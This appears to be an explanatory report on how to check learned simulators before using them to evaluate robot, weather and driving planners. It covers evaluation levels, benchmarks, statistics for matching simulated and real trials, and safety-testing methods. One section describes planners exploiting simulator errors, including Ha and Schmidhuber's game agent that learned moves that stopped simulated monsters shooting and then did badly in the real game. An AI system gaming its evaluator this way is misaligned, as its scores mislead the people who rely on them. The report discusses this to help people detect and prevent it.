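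That argument does not explain the result of the cyclone experiment, because Sun and colleagues judged all the models on the same storms, and only the models trained without strong cyclones failed so badly. The October studies also differ in that their records were local, so a temperature that was unprecedented in one place may have been common in the training data for another. A learned simulator may therefore cope with an event that is new to a location, but there is much less reason to trust it on an event that is new everywhere.

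Cyclone strength also remains difficult for general-purpose AI models. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that Google DeepMind's FGN located storms better than the European ensemble in about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 that they could compare, but tended to underestimate peak winds. Training on more relevant data seems to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a model trained on a cyclone database as well as general weather data forecast storm strength better than specialised physics-based models.

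The choice of score can reverse a ranking of models. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), AI models usually do better when a score penalises false alarms more than missed events, while physics-based models tend to do better when evaluators consider only the extremes that occurred. A hospital that would accept ten needless stops to prevent one collision should choose a score that penalises misses heavily.

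### The ladder from L0 to L7

Yu and colleagues find that papers on world models often claim more than their tests support, for example by using picture quality as evidence that a model can train robots. They sort tests into eight levels by how directly each one shows that a model is useful for decisions.

| Level | What it tests | How the hospital could test it |
|---|---|---|
| L0. Visual plausibility | Whether the output looks real | Ask people whether a simulated corridor looks like film |
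| L1. Logged-future prediction | Whether predictions match recordings kept out of training | Compare predicted frames with unused film |
| L2. Semantic alignment | Whether the output fits the instruction and the scene | Ask for a delivery to ward 3 and check where the robot goes |
| L3. Physical plausibility | Whether the output obeys basic physics and geometry | Check that beds do not pass through walls |
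| L4. Action controllability | Whether a different action causes the correct change | Brake a metre earlier and compare the change with reality |
| L5. Outcome fidelity | Whether the model predicts success, failure and reward correctly | Compare predicted collisions with those in foam-bed trials |
| L6. Policy evaluation | Whether the model ranks planners as reality does | Check that the safer of two planners in simulation is also safer in the corridor |
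| L7. Usefulness for planning | Whether using the model improves decisions | Train a planner in the simulator and see whether its real deliveries improve |

L4 is the first level at which the evaluator has to change an action and check the result. A model that showed the robot stopping safely whatever the planner did could pass every test from L0 to L3, because its video might look real, match the recordings, show the right ward and obey gravity. At L4, the engineers run the test twice from the same starting position and tell the robot to brake a metre earlier the second time. If the real robot stops a metre earlier but the simulated one stops only 10 centimetres earlier, the simulator has failed, however good its videos look.

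This is easy in conventional software, which can return to exactly the same state, but much harder in a corridor, where the floor dries and people move. Yu and colleagues suggest approximations such as carefully reset tabletop tasks or pairs of closely matched recordings.

L6 is weaker evidence than L7 because it uses a fixed set of planners. Training can produce a new planner that goes into situations none of the fixed planners reached, where the simulator may be wrong. But L7 results are harder to interpret because the robot may improve due to a better reward rule or training method, so Yu and colleagues recommend reporting L4 to L6 results alongside them.

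The levels are not strictly ordered, since a model can do badly on a low one and well on a high one. Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts a compressed description of the scene and can help a robot plan without producing realistic pictures. L1 can also penalise a good model when the future is uncertain. If a bed might roll left or right, a simulator that shows it going left will score badly against a recording of it going right.

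The ladder is an argument based on a survey, with no experiment to show that the higher levels predict real performance better. The paper accepts that picture quality could be a good substitute in some fields, provided someone has checked. Its main recommendation, that good results at low levels should not make up for failure at high ones, holds either way. It proposes pass-or-fail gates at L4, L5 and L6, so a simulator that looks beautiful but responds wrongly to the brakes would score zero overall.

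### Where the benchmarks fall on the ladder

Most familiar benchmarks are in the lower half of the scale. Yu and colleagues put VBench-type scores at L0. WorldModelBench covers L2 and L3, using human ratings and a trained AI judge to decide whether a video follows its instruction and obeys physics. It can detect an object that grows or shrinks for no reason, which a score for smoothness and sharpness could miss. But it evaluates only the finished video and doesn't test whether a different action would have had the right effect.

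WorldArena covers L0 to L4, L6 and L7. It scores video prediction on 16 measures and also tests how well each model produces training data, evaluates planners, and chooses actions. According to Yu and colleagues, its results show that visual quality and usefulness to a robot can diverge. In May 2026, *WorldArena 2.0*, by Shang, Tang and colleagues, added touch sensing, training inside the world model, and two tasks on a real robot, pouring water and wiping a table. They tested 12 models and found similar trends in simulation and reality, but a substantial gap in how useful the models were.

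Yu and colleagues' survey does not include the World Reasoning Arena (WR-Arena), but the benchmark's tasks suggest where it would fit. It tests whether a model can carry out several instructions in a row, stay consistent over long sequences, and help another AI system choose between actions. The first task looks like L4, but it is partly an L2 test because an AI judge scores it by watching the video. The long-sequence tests mostly measure appearance. One of them gives low scores to frozen scenes as well as jerky ones, because a motionless scene would otherwise count as perfectly smooth. The last task belongs near L7.

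Models had particular trouble with commands that changed the surroundings instead of the agent. Planning improved significantly only with models whose predictions were specific enough to act on, so good image quality alone was not enough. The PAN Team reports that models such as PAN gave the most balanced results. Because PAN is the team's own system, that ranking needs independent confirmation, but the team also found that every model, including PAN, deteriorated over long sequences.

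### Training and testing in the same model

When developers train and test a planner in the same model, the test can miss the model's flaws, as with the hospital simulator that has too much grip. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car trained in a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. The car may learn to drive too fast and still score well.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the car can see 50 metres ahead, and the wet road has a friction coefficient of 0.4. Ignoring reaction time, the car can stop within that distance from at most √(2 × 0.4 × 9.81 × 50) metres per second, or about 71 kilometres per hour. If the simulator uses 0.7, the limit appears to be 94 kilometres per hour. A planner rewarded for short journeys will learn to drive at nearly that speed, and it will stop in time in every simulated test. On the real road it would need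 almost 88 metres to stop, so it would hit an obstacle 50 metres away at about 62 kilometres per hour.

Running a million more tests in the same simulator would not reveal the problem. It would only make the score look more certain.

### How optimisation finds a simulator's errors

Training a planner in a simulator can amplify the simulator's errors as well as pass them on. The planner improves by trying many actions and keeping those that score best, which can include bad actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong about them.

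Suppose the hospital robot can choose between ten routes that all take 100 seconds. The simulator's predictions are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The fastest of the ten predictions will be about 85 seconds on average. The robot picks that route, which actually takes 100 seconds. With 1,000 equally good routes, the fastest prediction falls to about 68 seconds, but the route still takes 100. The more routes the robot compares, the more the simulator tends to underestimate the time for the one it picks, even though the simulator has no overall bias.

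When a planner has been optimised inside the model, Yu and colleagues call the difference between its predicted and real scores the exploitability gap. In the example, the gap grows from 15 seconds to 32 seconds.

In their 2018 paper *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, then trained an AI player entirely inside the imitation. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100. In the least random version of the imitation, the monsters failed to shoot fireballs no matter what the player did. The player averaged 2,086 steps there but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than the 210 achieved by random moves. In earlier experiments, the player had exploited the imitation more actively by moving in ways that kept the monsters from shooting.

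Making the imitation more random helped, because the player could no longer rely on a precise flaw in it. At the best setting, the player averaged 918 steps in training and 1,092 in the real game. With still more randomness, the real score fell to 753, so the developers had to test in the real game to find the right amount.

Short predictions can limit exploitation because they give errors less time to grow and the planner less room to use them. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated one-legged robot using only short predictions, each starting from a situation recorded in its actual environment. The robot's scores in the learned model and in that environment were closely correlated, and the researchers found little sign of exploitation. However, the "actual" environment was a conventional physics simulator, and in Ha and Schmidhuber's study it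 was a game. Results on real robots, such as those of Shang and colleagues, are harder to interpret because worn parts and noisy sensors can also widen the gap between the model and reality.

### A second simulator, uncertainty estimates and real checks

Developers can test a planner in a different simulator from the one they trained it in. In the skidding example, a second simulator with the correct friction would show the crash. This works only if the two simulators have different faults. Two neural networks trained on the same footage of dry roads could both be wrong about rain. The second simulator also stops being a useful test if developers keep adjusting the planner until it passes, because it has then become part of the training.

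Another remedy is to have the simulator estimate its own uncertainty. Developers often train several models and treat differences between their predictions as a warning. The planner can then avoid actions for which the predictions differ, or give those actions a lower score. Developers also need to check that the uncertainty estimates are accurate. For example, they might require that 95% of real stops fall within 10 centimetres of the prediction when the estimated uncertainty is low.

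The cyclone experiment shows how such warnings can fail. For Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran each of the five models trained without strong cyclones from 51 slightly different starting points. All 255 forecasts showed the storm weakening at first, and none came close to its real strength. The forecasts agreed because the models' training data had the same gap, so this agreement was no evidence that they were right.

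Checking against reality is the only one of these remedies that does not depend on another model. Yu and colleagues recommend searching for the plans that score highest in the simulator, carrying out a safe selection of them in reality or in a trusted simulator, and reporting how far the results fall short of the original scores. Zhang and colleagues want field tests whatever the simulated results, and they want reports of incidents after deployment to inform later standards.

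The hospital's engineers could take the 20 fastest deliveries the planner found in simulation and repeat them in the corridor with foam beds. A random sample would be less useful, since most deliveries would avoid the situations where the planner benefits from an error in the simulator. If the robot stops 40 centimetres from the foam in simulation but runs into it in the corridor, the engineers know which prediction to correct and can add the failed run to the training data.

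## Can a learned simulator replace real trials of a robot?

A learned simulator can already replace some of the trials developers run to find the best of several planners. It is much less reliable for estimating how often a planner fails, and the published studies hardly address the rare failures that could injure someone.

Developers want learned simulators to replace real trials because real trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluating a planner called OpenVLA took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. After each trial, somebody has to put a cup or block back, and it never ends up in exactly the same place. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight planners in 4,186 simulated trials, using about 100 hours of computing on a high-end graphics chip.

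### The standard experiment

To find out whether simulated trials deserve trust, researchers run the same planners in the simulator and on a real robot. Ma and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Run several planners on the real robot, and record the starting scene and the outcome of each trial.
2. Train the simulator on other recordings, so that it has never seen the test scenes.
3. Give the simulator the first camera image of each test trial. The planner chooses an action, the simulator predicts the next images, and the planner responds to those images until the task ends.
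4. Have people or an AI model judge from the generated video whether the task succeeded, and compare the results with the real ones.

This is a closed-loop test, at level L6 on the ladder of Yu and colleagues. The real and simulated trials only have to start from the same scene. If the real gripper knocks a cup over and the simulated one misses it, the two videos have little in common after that, so researchers compare success rates over many trials instead of frames.

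The fourth step adds another source of error, because a judge can misread a video. An AI judge might report a success when the simulated cup never moved. The final figures therefore depend on the accuracy of both the simulator and the judge.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose researchers test four planners and get these invented results:

| Planner | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Overstatement |
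|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| B | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| C | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| D | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

Most studies report the Pearson correlation, r. If planner i has a real success rate sᵢ and a simulated rate tᵢ, and the averages over all planners are s̄ and t̄, then

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

The correlation coefficient, r, is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. For these four planners, r is 1.

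Rank correlation, often written ρ, applies the same formula to the planners' ranks instead of their success rates. It is also 1 here, because the simulator puts all four planners in the right order. With eight planners, swapping two adjacent ones would lower it to about 0.98.

The mean absolute error is the average size of the differences, ignoring their direction. Here it is (40 + 30 + 20 + 10)/4, or 25 percentage points.

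Both correlations are perfect even though the simulator halves every planner's failure rate. A hospital that used the simulator to pick the best of the four planners would correctly choose D. But if it accepted any planner that fails at most 10% of the time, it would wrongly accept D, which fails 10% of the time in the simulator and 20% in reality.

### Comparisons with real robots

Several studies from 2026 compared learned simulators with real robots that handle objects. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a small simulator for each task on robot recordings that one person could collect in about six hours. Jeon and colleagues took their real-robot results from RoboArena, a public benchmark of robot trials, as did Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. In *Persistent Robot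 World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing simulator, Ctrl-World, on its own predictions so that errors would build up more slowly.

| Study | Planners | Basis for the comparison | Agreement with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four types, at several stages of training | Four tasks, with 20 matched starting scenes each | Strong positive correlation on every task |
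| Jeon and colleagues | Eight | 4,186 simulated trials and the RoboArena leaderboard | r = 0.989, ρ = 0.970 |
| Tu and colleagues | Six | 90 matched sessions per planner | r = 0.983, ρ = 0.956, mean absolute error 2.41 points |
| Bardhan and colleagues | Three | Three tasks | r = 0.822 |

These correlations are high but imprecise, because each is based on only a few planners. For six planners and an r of 0.983, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.85 to 0.998. If Bardhan and colleagues' figure comes from all nine combinations of planner and task, its range is roughly 0.35 to 0.96. Running thousands of simulated trials makes each planner's score more exact, but the correlation is still based on the same few planners.

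The correlation that Jeon and colleagues report also depends on how they score performance. Their r of 0.989 is between the leaderboard and a score from 0 to 5 that gives credit for partial progress. When they used the plain success rate instead, r fell to 0.901. Both figures used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they were 0.944 and 0.876. All four correlations are high enough to separate good planners from bad ones, but they don't measure how far the simulated success rates are from the real ones, because a leaderboard score is not a success rate.

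Tu and colleagues do report that difference, and an average error of 2.41 points is impressive. Their only ranking mistake was a tie between two planners whose real success counts differed by one in 90. But they gave the simulator the first image and the planner's whole sequence of actions, so the planner apparently never responded to the simulated images, which makes the test closer to a replay than to a closed loop. If the actions came from the real trials, a developer would have to run a new planner on a real robot before the simulator could evaluate it.

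Wang and colleagues did run closed-loop tests, but they drew the 20 starting scenes from the range they had trained the simulator on, so their results apply to familiar situations. With only 20 trials, a success rate of 80% also has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

More accurate video does not bring an equal improvement in agreement with real trials. Bardhan and colleagues' extra training produced more accurate video than Ctrl-World on about 98% of test clips, and people preferred it in 80% of comparisons. The correlation with real results rose only from 0.796 to 0.822, but a measure of ranking mistakes improved much more, from 0.053 to 0.006. That measure gives more weight to mistakes between planners whose real results differ widely.

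Ma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a larger study of seven video models. They find that a simulator's value for judging planners depends mostly on whether it keeps following the robot's actions over a long trial, and much less on how realistic it looks in the short term. Human annotators scored the simulated trials from 0 to 3, and a trial with the wrong outcome could get at most 1, no matter how good the video was. The study's 324,000 simulated "rollouts" are short segments, and a complete trial contains 20 to 30 of them, so the total is roughly 11,000 to 16,000 trials.

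### Unfamiliar scenes

A simulator would be most valuable if it could predict how a robot behaves in situations where nobody has tested it. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tested this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), using a simulator based on the company's Veo video generator. They ran eight versions of a planner on five tasks with a two-armed robot and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. They also edited the starting images to add new objects, distractions and backgrounds. The simulator predicted which versions would do better and which kinds of change would hurt performance most. This is stronger evidence for the simulator than a test on familiar scenes would be, although Google built the planner, the video generator and the test.

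Jeon and colleagues went further from their data by turning ordinary scenes into mine tunnels, operating rooms, spacecraft and other extreme settings. The planners' simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, so the planners kept nearly the same order when the simulated background changed. However, that leaderboard records trials in ordinary surroundings, and nobody ran the robots in a mine. A real mine might have dust on the camera and loose stones under the robot, which could change the order.

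### Comparisons with another simulator

Some studies compare a learned simulator with a conventional one instead of with a real robot. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that success rates in a model trained on 30,110 hours of robot demonstrations predict those in LIBERO, a physics simulator, with an r of 0.99. This comparison is a useful check because researchers can restart a physics simulator from exactly the same state as often as they like. But it shows only that the learned simulator agrees with LIBERO. If LIBERO's objects have too much grip, a learned simulator that reproduces its results perfectly will have the same fault.

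*BWM* (2026) presents an open-source learned simulator and keeps the two kinds of comparison separate. For the comparison with a physics simulator, its developers compare several versions of a planner by each version's average result across all tasks. On that test, their system came second on the WorldArena benchmark leaderboard.

The comparison with hardware covers one planner on six tasks and gives an r of 0.908. This figure measures something different from those in the table above. It shows that the simulator can rank tasks by how hard they are for this planner, but not that it can rank two planners on the same task. A hospital could use such a result to decide that its robot needs more practice with lifts than with doors, but not to choose between two suppliers.

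### Invented successes and underrated planners

The errors often make planners look better than they are. Wang and colleagues found that simulated scores tended to be slightly higher than real ones on three of their four tasks. Jeon and colleagues checked about 100 trials by hand and found that the AI judge scored them about one point higher than people did on the 0-to-5 scale. The judge sometimes reported a success or near-success when the scene had hardly changed.

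One likely cause is that robot recordings contain many more successes than failures. Tu and colleagues tested their simulator and six others on 100 successful and 100 failed trials. They used another model to infer the robot's actions from each generated video, then compared these with the robot's commands. All seven simulators followed the commands less accurately in the failed trials. For one of them, OSCAR, the error rose from 0.445 in successful trials to 0.712 in failed ones. The researchers think that simulators trained mostly on successes tend to turn a bad action into something that resembles a good one.

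To counter this, they altered successful actions, for example by making the gripper open too early, and trained their simulator to predict a physically plausible result. Before this training, a simulated cup could hang in the air after the gripper let go. After the training, it fell, and the gap between successful and failed trials almost disappeared (0.328 and 0.336).

Simulator errors can also make a good planner look bad. Jeon and colleagues found that their simulator broke down mainly when the robot touched an object, which might then fall apart or change shape. A judge who records only success or failure would blame the planner. A weak planner that never reaches the object doesn't trigger these errors, so they can hurt the strongest planners most.

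That is why the researchers adopted their scale from 0 to 5. A planner gets 3 points if the simulation breaks down at contact, and 4 if it breaks down later, while the robot is handling the object. The scale raised the rank correlation from 0.922 to 0.970. It is a sensible way to rank planners, but it omits information that a safety engineer needs, because a robot that would have crushed the cup gets the same 3 points as one that would have picked it up gently.

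### Published evidence for driving

Companies that develop driverless cars rely heavily on simulation, but they have published less evidence comparing simulated results with real ones. In February 2026 Waymo announced a learned simulator based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The announcement included generated scenes that a test fleet would almost never meet, such as a tornado and an elephant on the road, but no comparison of the outcomes of simulated and real drives.

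The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, compares learned simulators with real data. Each entry receives one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The organisers check how closely the simulated speeds, distances between road users, collisions and departures from the road match the recordings. This can show that simulated traffic is realistic on the whole, but not whether a particular driving planner would crash as often in the simulator as on the street, because the challenge does not test a planner in both places.

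Such a test would be difficult. A laboratory can return a mug to within a few millimetres of its original position, but a company can't ask the same cyclist to pull out again, and researchers can't stage a dangerous crash to complete a pair.

### Combining simulated and real trials

Developers can combine 10,000 cheap simulated trials with 100 expensive real ones. They can use the real trials to measure how much the simulated success rate exceeds the real one, then subtract the difference. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

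Suppose the hospital's engineers simulate 10,000 deliveries, of which 90% succeed. They also pick 100 starting situations at random from the same range of conditions, and run each one both in the simulator and in the corridor. The pairs turn out as follows:

| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 82 | 10 | 92 |
| Simulated failure | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

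The simulator reported 92 successes and the robot achieved 84, so the simulator overstated the success rate by 8 points. Subtracting those 8 points from 90% gives a combined estimate of 82%.

To find the margin of error, the engineers score each pair +1 for a false success, −1 for a false failure and 0 if the two results agree. The average of these scores is 0.08, and their variance is 0.12 − 0.08², or 0.1136. The 95% margin is then

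1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/10,000 + 0.1136/100) ≈ 0.066

or about 6.6 points either way. With the 100 real trials alone, the engineers would have estimated 84%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16/100), or about 7.2 points.

The 10,000 simulated deliveries have therefore improved the estimate about as much as 17 more real ones would have. Simulating a million would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs. The engineers now have to estimate how often the simulator is wrong instead of how often the robot fails. The simulator was wrong in 12 of the 100 pairs, almost as often as the robot failed.

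The gain would be large if the simulator predicted individual trials well. With one false success and one false failure in the 100 pairs, the margin would shrink to about 2.8 points, and the engineers would need around 640 real trials to match that margin without a simulator. The formula is rather rough with only two disagreements, however. A bad simulator can make the estimate worse. With 12 false successes and 8 false failures, the margin would grow to almost 9 points, and the engineers would do better to ignore the simulator.

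The engineers can guard against this by relying only partly on the simulator. The combined estimate is the real success rate plus the difference between the two simulated rates, or 84 + (90 − 92) = 82. The engineers can multiply that difference by a weight between 0 and 1, choosing the weight that gives the smallest margin. In this example the best weight is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 83% and a margin of about 6.3 points.

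A high correlation between planners does not guarantee a large gain, because this method needs the simulator and the real robot to agree on individual trials. In Tu and colleagues' study, the average error of 2.41 points is a net difference of 13 successes across 540 trials. The simulator could have been wrong in just 13 trials, or in 113 if 50 false successes and 50 false failures cancelled out.

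In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robots that handle objects. With a conventional physics simulator, they needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials for similarly precise results. That reduction is worthwhile for a laboratory, but they still needed most of the real trials.

The correction also applies only to the conditions and the planner used in the pairs. If the engineers measured an overstatement of 8 points on dry floors, it could be 30 on wet ones. They would need new pairs after a major update to the planner.

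### Choosing a planner and certifying one

Wang and colleagues argue that developers can use a simulator to pick promising candidates even if its scores are too high, because a planner that is much better in the simulator is probably better in reality too. The evidence supports this when the tasks are familiar and the differences between planners are large. If the hospital has ten versions of its planner, the engineers could simulate all ten and test the best two in the corridor. They should still measure the winner's success rate there, because picking the highest of ten simulated scores favours versions that benefit from the simulator's mistakes.

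Certification requires knowing the actual failure rate, which often has to be very low. Suppose the hospital will accept at most one dangerous collision in 10,000 deliveries, and the simulator predicts exactly one. If the engineers run 100 pairs, they will probably see no collisions in either the simulator or the real trials. The formula above would then give a margin of about 0.02 percentage points, but this margin is meaningless because the pairs include no collision that the simulator missed. Even if the simulator missed a collision in nearly 3% of deliveries, or almost 300 in 10,000, there would still be about a 5% chance that 100 pairs showed no disagreement. To rule out such errors, the engineers need far more real trials without a failure.

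The studies with real robots also measured mainly whether the robot completed its task, such as putting a mug on a plate or threading a rope through clips. A ranking by success can differ from a ranking by safety. One planner might complete 95% of its deliveries and drive into somebody in 1%, while another completes 85% and stops whenever it is uncertain. The hospital should prefer the second planner, even though the first would rank higher in every comparison described here.

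Simulators can still help find dangers. The Gemini Robotics team used its simulator to look for scenes where a planner would behave unsafely, without putting anybody at risk. If a simulated robot closes its gripper on a person's hand, the engineers have a specific scene to reproduce with a rubber hand, whether or not the simulator's overall failure rate is accurate. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the simulator may not be able to show the accident that matters.

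## How much testing does a planner need before deployment?

Suppose the hospital will accept one dangerous collision in 10,000 deliveries. Its robot must then make about 30,000 real deliveries without a dangerous collision before the engineers can claim, with 95% confidence, that it meets the limit. The same calculation applies to any planner, and for the rarest failures it requires more testing than anyone can do.

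### The failure-free rule

Let p be the chance of a dangerous collision on each delivery, and suppose one delivery has no effect on the next. The chance of completing n deliveries without a collision is (1 − p)^n. The engineers look for the value of p at which such a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record of n tests without a failure would occur less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but a clean record cannot show how much lower.

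| Deliveries without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 50 deliveries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300 | 200 days |
| 1 million | 0.0003%, or 1 in 330,000 | 55 years |

The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure in n trials, and to 6.3/n with two. A hospital that wants to allow for one collision during the test therefore has to plan for 47,000 deliveries instead of 30,000.

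The test also often fails robots that are safe enough. A robot that averages one collision every 20,000 deliveries is twice as safe as the hospital requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 deliveries without a collision. A robot ten times as safe as required would pass 74% of the time.

### Road deaths and aircraft software

Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Paddock warned at the time that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety, and Fortune (2016)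 reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles without an injury could be enough, because injuries are far more common than deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all arrived at billions of miles for deaths. It criticizes their use of the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

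The choice of 100 cars has also drawn criticism. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one contributor calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The calculation is correct, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show before deployment. Putting 100,000 cars on public roads would already be deployment, and it would involve everyone who shares those roads in the test.

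NASA engineers met the same obstacle with aircraft software in the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so a laboratory testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

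Butler and Finelli also examined two apparent shortcuts. The first is to predict a program's final reliability from how much it has improved as engineers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years.

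The other shortcut is to run tests faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a day. If each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test such a system in about 1.3 years. A flight-control computer processes at least ten inputs a second, so engineers have little waiting time to cut. The hospital's planner has the same problem because it sends wheel speeds many times a second.

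Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. But modest levels can be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Ten hospital robots, each making 50 deliveries a day, could complete 30,000 deliveries in two months. Whether testing can show that a planner is reliable enough depends mostly on how rare its failures have to be.

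### When a clean record misleads

The rule requires independent trials, conditions that match real use, and a system that stays the same. Suppose the engineers choose 100 situations and repeat each one 100 times. If the robot does the same thing on every repeat, their 10,000 deliveries contain only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. Road deaths are not independent either, because one crash can kill several people. Driverless Future therefore criticises RAND for counting deaths instead of fatal crashes.

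A robot's failure rate can rise when conditions change, even if the robot stays the same. If 1% of deliveries cross a wet floor, a record of 10,000 deliveries without a failure includes about 100 on wet floors, which puts an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate there. If the hospital starts mopping during visiting hours and 20% of deliveries cross a wet floor, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.6% without contradicting the record. The Department of Defense warns more generally that black-box software leads to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

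Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), accepts RAND's conclusion provided neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A developer who fixes a fault has a new system, so, strictly, the count of clean deliveries goes back to zero.

### Importance sampling

Simulated trials are cheaper, but simply repeating them is slow even in a simulator. Suppose the robot hits a bed only when the floor is wet, the load is heavy and the bed rolls out at the last moment, and these conditions coincide once in a million deliveries. The relative error of an estimated failure rate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of failures observed. To reduce the error to 10%, the engineers need 100 failures, which would take about 100 million simulated deliveries.

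Importance sampling reduces that number by making dangerous situations more common in the test and then correcting for having done so. The estimate of the failure rate is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where N is the number of runs and xᵢ is the situation in run i. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it does not. The frequency of that situation in the real corridor is f(xᵢ), and its frequency in the test is g(xᵢ), so f/g is the weight that each failure carries.

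If the engineers make the fatal combination 100,000 times as common, it occurs in 10% of the runs. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001, so the estimate is still 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million. With N runs, its relative error is √((1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × N)) = √(9/N). The error is therefore 10% with 900 runs, while plain sampling would need 100 million runs for the same accuracy.

The saving depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. Suppose the robot also hits people in wheelchairs once in a million deliveries, and the test almost never includes a wheelchair. The engineers would probably report one failure in a million, with an error of 10%, when the true rate was two in a million. A surprise can also make the estimate too high. A single failure in a situation that the test had made only 100 times as common would have a weight of 0.01. In 900 runs, it would raise the estimate from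 one in a million to about 12 in a million.

### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers can use a program to search for failures they don't know about. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to examine a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Their search found simulated encounters in which two aircraft came dangerously close despite its advice.

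The search program controls everything around the planner. At each time step it chooses a disturbance, such as a delayed camera image or a nurse stepping sideways, and the planner responds. The program earns a large reward for causing a collision but loses points for every unlikely disturbance, in proportion to the logarithm of its probability. It loses more points if the run ends far from a collision. Over thousands of runs, it learns to find the most probable way for the planner to fail.

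For example, the robot might hit a bed if its camera went black, which has a one-in-a-million chance, or if three images in a row arrived late, each with a 1 in 20 chance. If the delays are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 8,000. The natural logarithms of their probabilities add up to −9.0, compared with −13.8 for the black camera, so the search would favour the late images, and the engineers would know to fix the timing first.

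The method does not give a failure rate, because 1 in 8,000 is the probability of one route to a collision and there may be thousands of others. If the search finds no route to a collision, the planner may be good, or the search may have been too poor to find one.

### A faster driving test

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Shuo Feng, Haowei Sun and colleagues combined a learned search with importance sampling. They trained a neural network to control the traffic around a car under test. The other cars drove normally most of the time, but at critical moments the network could make one do something dangerous, such as cut in. The researchers gave each crash less weight the more they had raised its probability, so the estimated crash rate still applied to ordinary traffic.

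Such a network is hard to train because most driving is uneventful. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so the network learned only from situations where its choice could matter. They then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while feeding simulated traffic into its software. They reported that the method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

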